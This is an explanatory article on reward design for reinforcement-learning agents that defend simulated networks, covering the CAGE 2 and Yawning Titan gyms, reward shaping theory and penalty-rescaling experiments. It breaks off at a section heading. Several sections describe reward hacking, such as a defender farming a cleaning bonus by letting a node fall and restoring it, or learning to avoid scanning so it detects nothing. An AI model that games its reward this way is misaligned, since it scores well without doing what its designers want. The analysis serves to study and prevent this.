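# Reward design and learning stability in reinforcement learning for cyber environments

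## How agents are trained in simulated networks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Researchers have trained agents this way to play board games and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to defend computer networks, a field known as autonomous cyber defence. An agent cannot learn by trial and error on a working network, where a mistake might cut off real users, so it practises in a cyber gym, a simulated computer network for training agents. The defender in the simulation is called the blue agent, and the attacker is called the red agent.

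Some tasks have a natural reward, such as the win, loss or draw that ends a game of chess. Network defence has no such ending, and *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the defender never conclusively wins. The designer therefore has to decide how large the penalty is for an infected laptop, how much larger it is for an infected server, and whether the defender is also penalised for taking a machine offline to clean it. These choices affect how well the trained agent defends the network, whether training is stable, and whether the agent learns to score well without protecting anything.

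### One step of a cyber gym

A cyber gym runs in discrete steps. At the start of each step, the blue agent receives an observation, a list of numbers describing what the defender's monitoring shows of the network. The blue agent chooses one action, such as scanning for intruders or restoring a machine to its original condition. The red agent also acts, usually by following a fixed script. The simulator then updates the network and returns a reward and the next observation.

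*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates et al., 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, gives a typical set of rewards: −2 when the attacker compromises a host (a machine on the network), −1 for restoring a host, and +0.1 for leaving things alone. The blue agent's environment is everything apart from the agent itself, including the machines, the attacker and, in some gyms, simulated employees doing their work.

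Real attackers do not take turns, so the order of moves within a step is a convention of each simulator. In Yawning Titan, one of the two gyms most relevant here, the red agent moves, then the blue agent, and then the simulator returns the reward. The order is less clear in the other, CAGE Challenge 2. Ecosyste.ms' *cyborg_plus_plus*, a copy of a developer guide from the Alan Turing Institute, describes both agents as choosing their moves based on the network's state before the step, so the blue agent learns of the red agent's latest move only a step later. If the two moves conflict, a priority table determines which takes effect. A reward computed at the end of a step also misses any machine that the red agent takes over and the blue agent restores within that step, so Bates and colleagues judge their agents by a separate ground truth score that counts such machines.

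### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The **state** is the full condition of the simulated network at a given moment. Most learning algorithms assume that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. In network defence, the agent rarely sees the state. Hicks and colleagues note that a single workstation's disk may hold a terabyte of information, and no algorithm could take in that much for every machine on a network. The agent instead receives an observation, which is a summary and can be wrong. For example, a host with an undetected intruder may look exactly like a clean one. Because of this **partial observation**, the assumption that only the present matters holds only roughly for what the agent sees.

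A **policy** is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses its next action. An **episode** is one complete run of the task, from a starting state to a fixed number of steps or a final state. The **return** is the sum of the rewards from some point onward, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ is the **discount factor**, a number between 0 and 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

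The discount factor matters a good deal when rewards come late. Bates and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.99 for their agents. At that setting, the last reward of a 100-step episode counts for about 37% of its full value at the start. At 0.9, it would count for about 0.003%, and the agent would have almost no incentive to pursue it.

The **value function** gives the expected return from a state, assuming the agent follows a particular policy from then on. If the defender earns a reward of +1 for every step on which the network is clean, a state from which it can keep the network clean for 100 more steps has a value of about 63 at a discount factor of 0.99. If the defender is about to lose control permanently, the value is close to zero, even when the network still looks healthy. Learning algorithms rely heavily on estimates of this value because the reward for a single step is weak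 evidence of whether an action was good.

### Two learning algorithms

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is among the most widely used algorithms for training cyber-defence agents. It adjusts the policy directly. The agent plays a batch of steps with its current policy, and the algorithm then estimates the *advantage* of each action the agent took: how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from the same state. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. It usually trains two neural networks side by side, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value function and so supplies the average for comparison. One lucky or unlucky batch could push the policy a long way in a bad direction, and PPO guards against this by clipping. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber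 Security Agents*, give the quantity it maximises:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

$A_t$ is the advantage, and $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, if an action has a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.50, raising its probability above 0.60 does not increase the value of the formula any further. The agent has to collect fresh experience before the policy can move much more.

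A deep Q-network, or DQN, uses a neural network to estimate, for each action in each state, the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts as well as it can afterwards. The policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. DQN keeps past steps in a memory and trains on random samples from it, whereas PPO discards its experience after each round of updates. The DQN agent also acts at random some of the time so that it tries different actions. Bates and colleagues start with every action random and reduce the share to 0.5%. In its basic form, DQN spreads the effect of a reward back one state at a time, so a reward at the end of a long episode takes many updates to influence the first decisions.

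### Yawning Titan

Yawning Titan is a deliberately simple simulator from the UK government. *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (Andrew, Spillard and colleagues, 2022) introduced it. It represents a network as a graph, with nodes for machines and lines for possible connections, and leaves out operating systems, passwords and network protocols. Each node has a vulnerability score between 0 and 1, and markers for whether it is isolated, whether the attacking red agent controls it, and whether the defending blue agent knows that. The last two markers can differ, which allows the simulator to represent imperfect detection. The project's page, *YAWNING TITAN*, describes it as a simulator for training only defenders, against attackers that act according to set probabilities.

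Whether an attack works depends on the attacker's skill $S$ and the node's vulnerability $v$. The chance of success, in per cent, is

$$\frac{100\,S^2}{S + (1 - v)}$$

An attacker of skill 0.5 succeeds a quarter of the time against a node of vulnerability 0.5. Against a node of vulnerability 1, the probability of success equals the attacker's skill, so an attacker of skill 1 always succeeds.

Experimenters can switch actions in the gym on and off, and they have simplified it further to study rewards. *Less is more?* (2025) and later Bates and colleagues place the nodes in a single line with one entry point. The attacker can spread only from a node it already holds, and its attacks always succeed. In the 2026 experiments, the attacker strikes on 90% of its moves and does nothing on the rest, and the networks range from 2 to 50 nodes. The blue agent can scan the network or restore a node, and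 in a second version it can also place a decoy. These set-ups are much simpler than a real office network, but for some of them researchers can calculate the best possible result and check whether a trained agent reaches it.

### CAGE Challenge 2

The Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE) is a series of public competitions in which teams submit defending agents. The second challenge, which runs on a simulator called CybORG, has become a common benchmark. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the challenge's network as one that supports a factory. The network has 13 hosts in three subnets, with firewalls between them. The first subnet contains five user hosts, the second contains three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine, and the third contains three operational hosts and the operational server, on which the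 factory depends. The attacker starts on a user host from which the defender can never remove it, and has to pass through the enterprise subnet to reach the operational server.

The blue agent has 145 actions. Two of them, doing nothing and monitoring the whole network, need no target. The other 143 come from 11 kinds of action on each of 13 hosts: analysing the host, removing an intruder, restoring the host, and placing eight types of decoy. Once an intruder has full control of a host, removal fails and only restoring the host works. The agent observes 52 bits, four for each host, covering signs of scanning or intrusion and the level of access the intruder seems to have.

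The attackers follow scripts. B-line starts with the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without the layout and tries to take every host in one subnet before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, to test whether a defender can recognise that there is no threat. Kiely and colleagues ran each submitted defender against B-line and Meander for 1,000 episodes at each length of 30, 50 and 100 steps. The best possible score is zero. Over 100 steps against B-line, one of the better entries averaged between −11.8 and −11.0, and one of the weaker ones between −31.3 and −29.1.

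Scores from different releases of the software are not directly comparable. After two bug fixes in August 2022, Bates and colleagues retrained the winning agent, and it scored −15.99 over 100 steps against B-line, compared with −13.76 in the competition. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) reports further faults, including a reward penalty that only certain kinds of intrusion reliably triggered. It presents a repaired version of the software and MiniCAGE, a rewrite that runs up to about a thousand times faster when many simulations run in parallel. Bates and colleagues, who trained their 2026 agents in MiniCAGE, say it has the same actions as the original, but Emerson and colleagues say they merged the decoys into a single action per host.

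### Two default rewards

Kiely and colleagues write the CAGE 2 reward, which the simulator computes at every step, as

$$R = -0.1\,(h - 1) - s - b - 10\,d$$

where $h$ is the number of ordinary hosts under the attacker's full control and $s$ the number of servers. The term $b$ is 1 if the blue agent restores a machine on that step, and $d$ is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. Subtracting 1 from $h$ excuses the defender for the starting host, which it cannot win back.

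Suppose the attacker holds two more user hosts and one enterprise server, giving the defender a penalty of 1.2 per step. Restoring the server removes its penalty of 1 but adds a penalty of 1 for the action, so the total for that step is still 1.2 (if the restoration takes effect before the simulator calculates the penalty). Every later step then has a penalty of 0.2, as long as the attacker stays out. Restoring a user host is much less worthwhile, because the penalty for the action equals the penalty for leaving the host compromised for ten steps. This is one of several biases that Bates and colleagues find in the reward function.

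Published accounts differ on when the largest penalty, −10, applies. Kiely and colleagues apply it to each successful disruptive act. According to the developer guide on Ecosyste.ms, it applies on every step until the blue agent restores the server, whether or not the attacker acts again. A single disruption left unrepaired for five steps would reduce the reward by 10 under the first account and by 50 under the second.

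Yawning Titan's published reward puts its weight elsewhere. Bates and colleagues reproduce its main terms from the project's code and leave out further conditions.

| Event | CAGE 2 | Yawning Titan |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker holds machines | −0.1 per user or operational host, −1 per server, each step | −1 per compromised node, once more than 30% are compromised |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | −10 | no such event |
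| Blue agent restores a machine | −1 | −1 |
| Blue agent isolates a node | no such action | −10 |
| Blue agent adds a decoy or deceptive node | 0 | −8 |
| Blue agent lowers a node's vulnerability | no such action | −0.5 for the action, plus 4 times the reduction |
| Blue agent does nothing | 0 | +0.5 |

Penalizing isolation is sensible because a defender could otherwise secure the network by disconnecting every node. Andrew and colleagues penalized actions in their own experiments to rule out that kind of trivial solution. But this doesn't explain why the penalty for isolating a node is ten times the penalty for restoring one. Bates and colleagues found no justification for the sizes of the penalties and call them arbitrary. The bonus for doing nothing is odder, because under the terms in the table, an agent that sits idle for 100 steps while the attacker holds no more than 30% of the network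 receives +50, while an agent that spends those steps restoring nodes loses 100.

### What "sparse" means

People who design rewards often call them sparse or dense, but the word "sparse" conflates how often the agent receives a reward during an episode with how many of the possible states offer one.

The share of states that give a reward can differ greatly from how often an agent receives it. Suppose a defending agent gets +1 on each step when the attacker holds none of a network's ten nodes. If a state records only which nodes are compromised, the network has 1,024 possible states, and only one gives the reward. But an episode begins in or near that state, and a defender that stays there collects the reward on every step. In one set of experiments by Bates and colleagues, agents trained on this reward averaged 100 out of a possible 100. If the agent instead gets −1 when the attacker holds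 all ten nodes, only one state gives the penalty, and a competent defender never reaches it.

A **sparse reward** is zero in most states and given only when a stated condition holds, which may happen many times in an episode. A **dense reward** varies at nearly every step with the state of the network, the action taken, or both. An **episode-end reward** is given once, at the end of the episode, and depends on the outcome. For example, the agent might receive +1 after the hundredth step if the operational server never went down. Many final states could satisfy that condition, but the agent receives no reward signal for the first 99 steps.

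The same three researchers have called the CAGE 2 reward both sparse and dense. In their 2023 paper, Bates and colleagues called it sparse because a network defender only occasionally receives a penalty for a failure, whereas a video game player regularly earns points for progress. When they replaced the zeros with a small bonus, they described the result as less sparse because the agent received a signal more often. In 2026 they called the CAGE 2 reward dense and highly engineered because it assigns numbers to a wide range of states and actions. By the definitions above, the 2026 label is correct.

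There was a reason for the earlier label, though. Against a poor defender, the attacker soon holds several machines, and the CAGE 2 reward gives the defender a penalty at almost every step. As the defence improves, more steps return zero. The frequency of nonzero rewards therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward function, and it changes during training even though the set of states that give a nonzero reward stays fixed.

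## What theory says about when and how to reward

### The cost of waiting

Suppose a task consists of five choices in a row, each with ten options, only one of them right. If the agent earns a reward only for getting all five right, an untrained agent that picks at random succeeds about once in 100,000 episodes. Until its first success, every episode earns zero reward, which gives the learning algorithm no basis for ranking the options. If the designer instead rewards each correct choice as the agent makes it, the agent needs about ten episodes to find the first correct option. It can then repeat that option while it spends about ten more finding the second, and it finds all five in about 50 episodes.

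When an agent must make $n$ choices among $k$ options each, the search grows as $k^n$ if the reward comes only at the end and as $k \times n$ if it comes at every stage. With ten options per choice, going from five choices to six multiplies the first figure by ten and adds ten to the second. This is the usual argument for dense rewards, and it is strong for tasks with this structure, such as when a red agent earns nothing until it reaches the last machine in a network.

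A blue agent's network usually starts clean or nearly clean, so the agent can collect the sparse reward for a clean network from the first steps and often doesn't have to search for it.

### Credit assignment

After an agent finds a reward, it still has to work out which of its earlier actions led to it, a problem called credit assignment. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) trace the difficulty to how learning algorithms estimate future reward, and find that delayed rewards harm the two basic estimation methods differently.

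Temporal-difference learning, the method behind DQN, passes a late reward back one state at a time. For example, a chain of states might have a single reward of 1 at the end and no discounting. All estimates start at zero, and each update closes a tenth of the gap between a state's estimate and the value passed back to it. On the first pass through the chain, only the last state's estimate changes, rising to 0.1. On the second pass, the estimate for the state before it rises to 0.01. The estimate for the state five steps from the reward first changes on the fifth pass, rising by 0.00001, and needs 47 passes in total to get halfway to its correct value.

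In the simple chain, the number of passes needed to correct this bias grows only in proportion to the delay, reaching about 1,000 for a state 100 steps from the reward, even though the size of the first update shrinks exponentially. Arjona-Medina and colleagues state that the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the delay, but this does not hold for every task.

Monte Carlo learning waits until the episode is over and uses the total reward that followed each action. This removes the bias but adds noise, because the total also reflects everything else that happened. Suppose each of 100 steps adds an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and two actions differ by one point in expected reward. Comparing them with a standard error of half a point takes eight tries of each action if the agent sees the reward for that step alone, but 800 tries of each if it sees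 only the episode's total, whose standard deviation is 10. PPO usually blends the two methods, using its critic to reduce the noise but introducing some bias.

RUDDER, a proposed remedy for delayed rewards, trains a neural network on finished episodes to predict the total reward from what has happened so far. At each step, it rewards the agent with the change in that prediction. If placing a decoy raises the prediction from 0.4 to 0.7, the agent immediately receives a reward of 0.3. The rewards in an episode still add up to the original total, so the best policy stays the same. If the redistribution is perfect, no action changes the rewards the agent can expect later, so the agent can judge each action by its immediate reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues report much faster learning on artificial tasks with delayed rewards and better scores than plain PPO on Atari games, most clearly in games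 where the reward comes late.

Redistributing reward cannot help an agent that has never succeeded, because it has received no reward to redistribute. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), which compares training methods for language models, including group-based ones, reports a related result from tests that rewarded only an exactly correct finished sequence. The bottleneck in those tests was extracting a useful signal from rare rewards, not the variance of the updates.

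### Whether a final score can replace step-by-step rewards

Experiments with language models seemed to support rewarding every step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared models trained to recognise good solutions to mathematics problems. Some learned from a mark on each step (process supervision) and others from a mark on the whole solution (outcome supervision). Each model then picked the best of 500 attempts at a problem, and those trained on step-by-step marks did better at every quantity of training data.

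Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that such gaps probably come from the algorithms and not from a shortage of information in the final marks. They consider a learner with a fixed collection of recorded episodes, each labelled only with its total reward. The learner looks for a reward function, defined on single steps, whose sums best match the recorded totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards and runs any standard algorithm on the result. For a policy $\pi$, the error in the estimated value is at most of order

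$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $n$ the number of recorded episodes, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. The true reward function has to be among the candidates. $C$ measures coverage: it is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state and how often the recorded policy did.

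Jia and colleagues show that, around states that appear often in the records, a wrong reward function cannot match every total by rewarding one step too much and another too little. Many different beginnings and endings pass through such a state. If the errors before or after it varied much, they could not cancel in every combination, and some totals would not match.

They conclude that outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where $H$ is the horizon. Those factors can be large. Under the formula, episodes ten times as long need a thousand times as many records to keep the same guaranteed error. The coverage term, $C$, matters even more, as the five-choice task shows. Suppose the records come from an agent that chose at random, and the final score is the number of correct choices. Each correct option appears in a tenth of the records,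 so $C$ is 10, and a few hundred records are enough to identify the correct option at every stage. Now suppose the final score is 1 for five correct choices and 0 for anything else. The reward is then attached to making the correct last choice after four correct ones. A perfect policy does this in every episode and the random agent in one episode out of 100,000, so $C$ is 100,000. The theorem still holds, but the larger $C$ means that learning from the delayed reward again requires many more records.

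In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) study learning from a single score per episode. When that score is the sum of the step rewards, they prove that a learner with good coverage needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, and that no method can do better in general. The known lower bound with a label on every step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of $H$ purely to combining many rewards into one number, since their hardest case has only two actions per step and deterministic state changes. Their exponents are not directly comparable with those of Jia and colleagues, who cap the whole episode's reward at 1, because Ren and Xie let each step's reward go up to 1.

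When a score requires every step to succeed, the number of episodes needed for learning can provably grow as $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, even with good coverage of individual states and actions. With 20 steps and two actions at each, a learner can need more than 260,000 episodes to be sure of a reasonable policy.

This applies to episode-end rewards for network defence. After the last step, a defender could receive either the number of steps on which the operational server stayed up, or +1 if it stayed up throughout and nothing otherwise. The first reward is a sum over steps, while the second is an all-or-nothing test. The $2^H$ result is a worst case, and a real network may tolerate many mistakes, but a designer who can only give reward at the end has good reason to use the count.

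Also unlike the learner that Jia and colleagues study, an agent in a cyber gym gathers its own experience, which is poor while the agent is untrained. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to this setting in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. They replace $C$ with coverability, a property of the task that is small when a single spread of experience could represent everything that any policy might do. When coverability is bounded, their algorithm learns from final totals at nearly the rate possible with step rewards, losing a factor of about $H$. But they also construct two-step tasks where the gap is exponential. If the reward depends on $d$ features of the situation in a particular way, the number of episodes an agent needs grows as $d^2$ when it sees both rewards, but exponentially in $d$ when it sees only their sum.

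None of these theorems is about PPO or DQN. Chen and colleagues' algorithm searches jointly over reward functions and value functions, which they call computationally inefficient except in a simpler version for tasks without random transitions. The results show how much information a final score contains, but not that the algorithms used in cyber gyms can extract it.

### Potential-based shaping

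If the original reward comes too rarely or too late, a designer can use reward shaping, which adds reward terms to guide the agent. The risk is that the agent learns to pursue the added rewards instead of the original one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, says that step-by-step rewards in general give denser feedback but are easier for the agent to hack if badly specified.

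In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping that avoids this risk. The designer assigns each state a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ the term

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent therefore earns something for moving to a better state and loses it again for moving back. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted additions are

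$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})\big]$$

The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels with the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ that comes from the second, and so on down the line, like the sections of a collapsing telescope. What remains is

$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the episode never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1, and the potential is bounded, the first of these terms tends to zero. The second depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't control. Every policy's value from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

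For example, with $\gamma = 1$, a defender that earns +1 for each node it cleans can collect +50 in 100 steps by repeatedly letting a node fall on one step and cleaning it on the next. A defender that never loses the node earns nothing. If the reward is instead the change in $\Phi$, where $\Phi$ is minus the number of compromised nodes, losing the node gives −1, cleaning it gives +1, and each cycle totals 0. For comparison, the table also includes a reward of −1 per step for each compromised node.

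| Behaviour over 100 steps | +1 per node cleaned | −1 per compromised node, each step | Change in $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never loses the node | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loses and cleans it 50 times | +50 | −50 | 0 |
| Loses it on step 1 and leaves it | 0 | −100 | −1 |

The potential barely distinguishes between the three behaviours, and the −1 in the last row is an end effect that the designer has to remove. The original reward therefore has to define the goal, and potential-based shaping only gives earlier feedback on progress towards it. The penalty for each compromised node, by contrast, is a dense reward that itself defines a goal, and adding it to another reward can change which policy is best.

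With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent receives −0.99 for losing the node and +1 for cleaning it one step later. Discounted to the earlier step, the +1 is worth 0.99, so the cycle still sums to zero. The rewards no longer cancel exactly if the designer leaves $\gamma$ out of the formula.

How much shaping helps depends on the potential. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. Every optimal action then has an expected shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative one, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. But a designer who knew that function would not need to train an agent. A cruder potential still leaves the best policy unchanged, but it does not guarantee that the agent will learn it quickly. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that learning can still be exponentially slow.

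A practical compromise is to use the value function of some ordinary policy as the potential. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each action with its advantage, measured against any fixed policy, leaves the best policy unchanged. On average, the advantage equals the original reward plus the change in the fixed policy's value function, so the method is a form of potential-based shaping. They also prove that using each action's expected return as the reward, without subtracting the value of the state, can make an inferior policy look best. The agent is then rewarded repeatedly for being in a good position, just as the cleaning bonus rewards it repeatedly for the same node. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) instead builds a dense reward from earlier successes. It gives more reward for states from which success is likely and adds this to the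 original outcome reward, aiming to preserve the best policies.

### Final states and hidden states

Cyber gym episodes usually stop after a fixed number of steps, so the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ doesn't vanish. It rewards the agent for the state in which the episode happens to stop. Suppose the original reward subtracts 1 point for each restoration and otherwise penalises only disruption of the operational server. On the last step, an infected laptop can no longer lead to any disruption, so restoring it only loses a point. If the potential is −2 for each infected machine, shaping adds 2 points for restoring the laptop, and the agent gains 1 point overall from an action that the original reward penalises.

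The remedy, which Marek Grześ gave in 2017, is to set the potential of every final state to zero. In the example, the defender then receives +2 on the last step whether or not it restores the laptop, so restoring it is once again a waste. The +2 only returns the 2 points the defender lost when the laptop was infected. The rule has to cover every way an episode can end, including the time limit.

When the defender cannot see the true state, the simulator can still use it to compute the potential during training, because it tracks which nodes the attacker holds. Nobody can compute this potential outside the simulator. The shaping terms telescope along every possible sequence of states, whatever the agent observes, so they preserve the ranking of policies. Learning may still suffer, however. If an intruder takes a node undetected, the agent loses a point and nothing in its observation explains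 why. The share of clean-looking hosts that are infected also changes as the policy changes, so the values the critic must learn keep shifting.

The designer could instead compute the potential from the observation, for example as minus the number of *detected* intrusions. A scan that reveals an intruder then subtracts a point from the agent's reward, and removing the intruder adds it back. These changes telescope, so their sum is still zero and the best policy doesn't change, but an agent early in training may learn to avoid scanning before it learns what scanning is good for. A plain penalty on every step for each detected intrusion is worse because it creates a permanent incentive not to scan, since a defender that detects nothing is never penalized.

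If the simulator computes a potential only at the end of each step, the potential, like an ordinary reward, misses any node that the attacker takes and the defender restores within that step. This happens even if the simulator computes the potential from the true state.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Sometimes a designer wants to replace penalties with bonuses, or the reverse, without changing the goal. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step increases the return of a $T$-step episode by

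$$c\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1})$$

If every episode has the same length, this amount is the same for every policy, and the best policy doesn't change. The experiments of Bates and colleagues use episodes of exactly 100 steps, so a reward of +1 for a clean network and 0 otherwise sets the same goal as 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. (The result concerns the best policy, not how training gets there, and shifts of this kind do affect PPO in practice.)

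This is also a useful check on which rewards differ. Bates and colleagues call a reward of +1 when no node is compromised *sparse positive*, and a reward of −1 when all nodes are compromised *sparse negative*. Adding a constant cannot turn one into the other. Subtracting 1 from the sparse positive reward gives a penalty whenever *any* node is compromised, while the sparse negative reward gives one only when all of them are.

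The result fails when the agent can end the episode, because the agent then stops receiving the constant. Suppose a defender can end the episode early by shutting down the whole network. It loses a point on every step when the attacker holds a node, and even with its best defence it expects 30 such steps out of 100. Defending has an expected return of −30 and shutting down at once returns 0, so shutting down is the best policy. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, defending returns +70 on average and shutting down returns at most +1. Conversely, an agent that loses a point per step until it finishes a task has an incentive to finish quickly, but adding 2 points per step gives it an incentive never to finish.

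### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether one reward can safely stand in for another. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its value under the substitute, or proxy. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

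$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, which represents what the designer wants. To prevent this, the proxy must never reverse the true reward's ordering of two policies, though it may rank them equally when the true reward does not.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. Ignoring differences in importance can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2 points, rewarding each with 1 point is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, equal rewards are hackable, because they rank the attic and bedroom together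 (truly worth 2.5 points) above the kitchen alone. In this example, a simplification is safe only if the omitted details together matter less than the ones the proxy keeps.

The same test applies to the rewards for network defence. Suppose two defenders each protect a ten-node network for 100 steps. The first keeps every node clean for 50 steps and loses all ten for the other 50. The second has one compromised node throughout. A sparse positive reward of 1 per fully clean step gives the first defender 50 and the second 0. A penalty of 1 per compromised node per step gives the first −500 and the second −100. The two rewards rank the defenders in opposite order, so the pair is hackable, whichever one matches what the network's owner wants. If an attacker can steal everything of value through one compromised node, the owner may well prefer the first defender.

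Skalse and colleagues prove that examples like this are almost unavoidable. If the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions partly at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them values all policies equally. This is because a policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. Each reward function therefore has a constant slope over the visit counts. If two rewards slope in different directions, some small change of policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help, because small changes in every direction are still possible among them.

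If only finitely many policies are possible, as when the agent must always take the same action in the same state, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and still ranks some policies above others. But it may not be one a designer would think of, and it may not be a simplification, which gives equal value to some policies that the true reward ranks differently and otherwise keeps the same order. In an environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that for each possible ranking of the four fixed policies, only one of the six pairs could be made equal without making all four equal.

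By this standard, potential-based shaping with the right final states is safe because it preserves the whole ranking of policies, but the cleaning bonus is not safe. A reward that drops terms, as the sparse rewards do, has no general guarantee of preserving the ranking. A dense reward with many hand-set penalties has no guarantee either, unless its values happen to match what the owner wants closely enough to produce the same ranking.

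The definition is deliberately strict, and Skalse and colleagues suggest it may be too strict. It gives a tiny reversal the same weight as a disastrous one, and it includes pairs of policies that no training run would ever encounter. It also assumes a finite environment in which the reward depends only on the current state and action. A hackable proxy may therefore work well in practice. In earlier experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and observed reward hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues advise using a proxy to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deploying it.

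## Experiments with rescaled penalties, bonuses and curiosity

In theory, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, while adding a bonus on some steps can change it. These facts don't show how well PPO will learn from the altered rewards. In 2023, Bates and colleagues ran what appears to be the first systematic test of this in CAGE 2, using rescaled penalties, added bonuses and a curiosity reward.

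Their baseline was the retrained winner of the competition, a PPO agent with a fixed rule that always places the most effective decoy available on a host. For each altered reward and each attacker, they trained 15 models from scratch for 75,000 episodes, although scores barely improved after 50,000, and evaluated them over 1,000 episodes at each episode length. At every step, the simulator returned both the altered reward, which the agent learned from, and the original reward, which the researchers used for scoring, so all the results are on the same scale.

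The table gives average scores over 100 steps, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Training reward | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Original penalties | −16.0 (5.5) | −17.0 (4.3) |
| All penalties ten times smaller | −15.9 (5.3) | −43.7 (4.8) |
| All penalties ten times larger | −16.1 (5.7) | −17.2 (8.2) |
| Uneven: only the larger penalties multiplied by ten | −15.7 (4.9) | −42.2 (6.5) |
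| Bonus of 0.1 on penalty-free steps | −15.5 (5.0) | −17.0 (5.8) |
| Bonus of 1 on penalty-free steps | −15.8 (5.1) | −17.2 (6.4) |
| Curiosity bonus | −18.1 (10.0) | −19.0 (7.8) |

### Rescaled penalties

The uneven version kept the penalty of 0.1 unchanged and multiplied the penalties of 1 and 10 by ten. Against B-line, all three rescaled versions ended close to the baseline and differed mainly in how fast they learned. The two with enlarged penalties led for the first 10,000 episodes, and the one with reduced penalties took much longer to catch up. Bates and colleagues attribute this delay to a weak learning signal.

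Against Meander, the shrunken and uneven versions did far worse. Agents trained on shrunken penalties averaged −7.1 over 30 steps, −17.0 over 50 and −43.7 over 100. After the 30th step, they lost about half a point per step, compared with 0.16 for the baseline, and agents trained on the uneven version lost points at nearly the same rate. The standard deviations stayed small, which suggests steady losses rather than occasional −10 penalties. If the attacker permanently held the four user hosts that the defender can win back, the defender would lose 0.4 per step, so these agents may have protected the servers and left those hosts to the attacker. This is an inference from the scores, since the paper doesn't report which machines the agents lost.

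In the uneven version, an agent might do this because restoring a user host may be penalized as much as leaving it compromised for the whole episode. If the rescaling covered restorations too, their penalty rose from 1 to 10, while the penalty for a compromised user host stayed at 0.1 per step, which adds up to 10 over a 100-step episode.

Shrinking every penalty equally does not change such trade-offs, so the problem there must lie in training. One possible cause is the entropy bonus, a small term in PPO's training formula that encourages the agent to keep varying its actions. When rewards are ten times smaller, advantages are too, so the entropy bonus has ten times as much relative weight unless the software rescales the advantages. The experiment did not test this explanation.

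### A bonus for penalty-free steps

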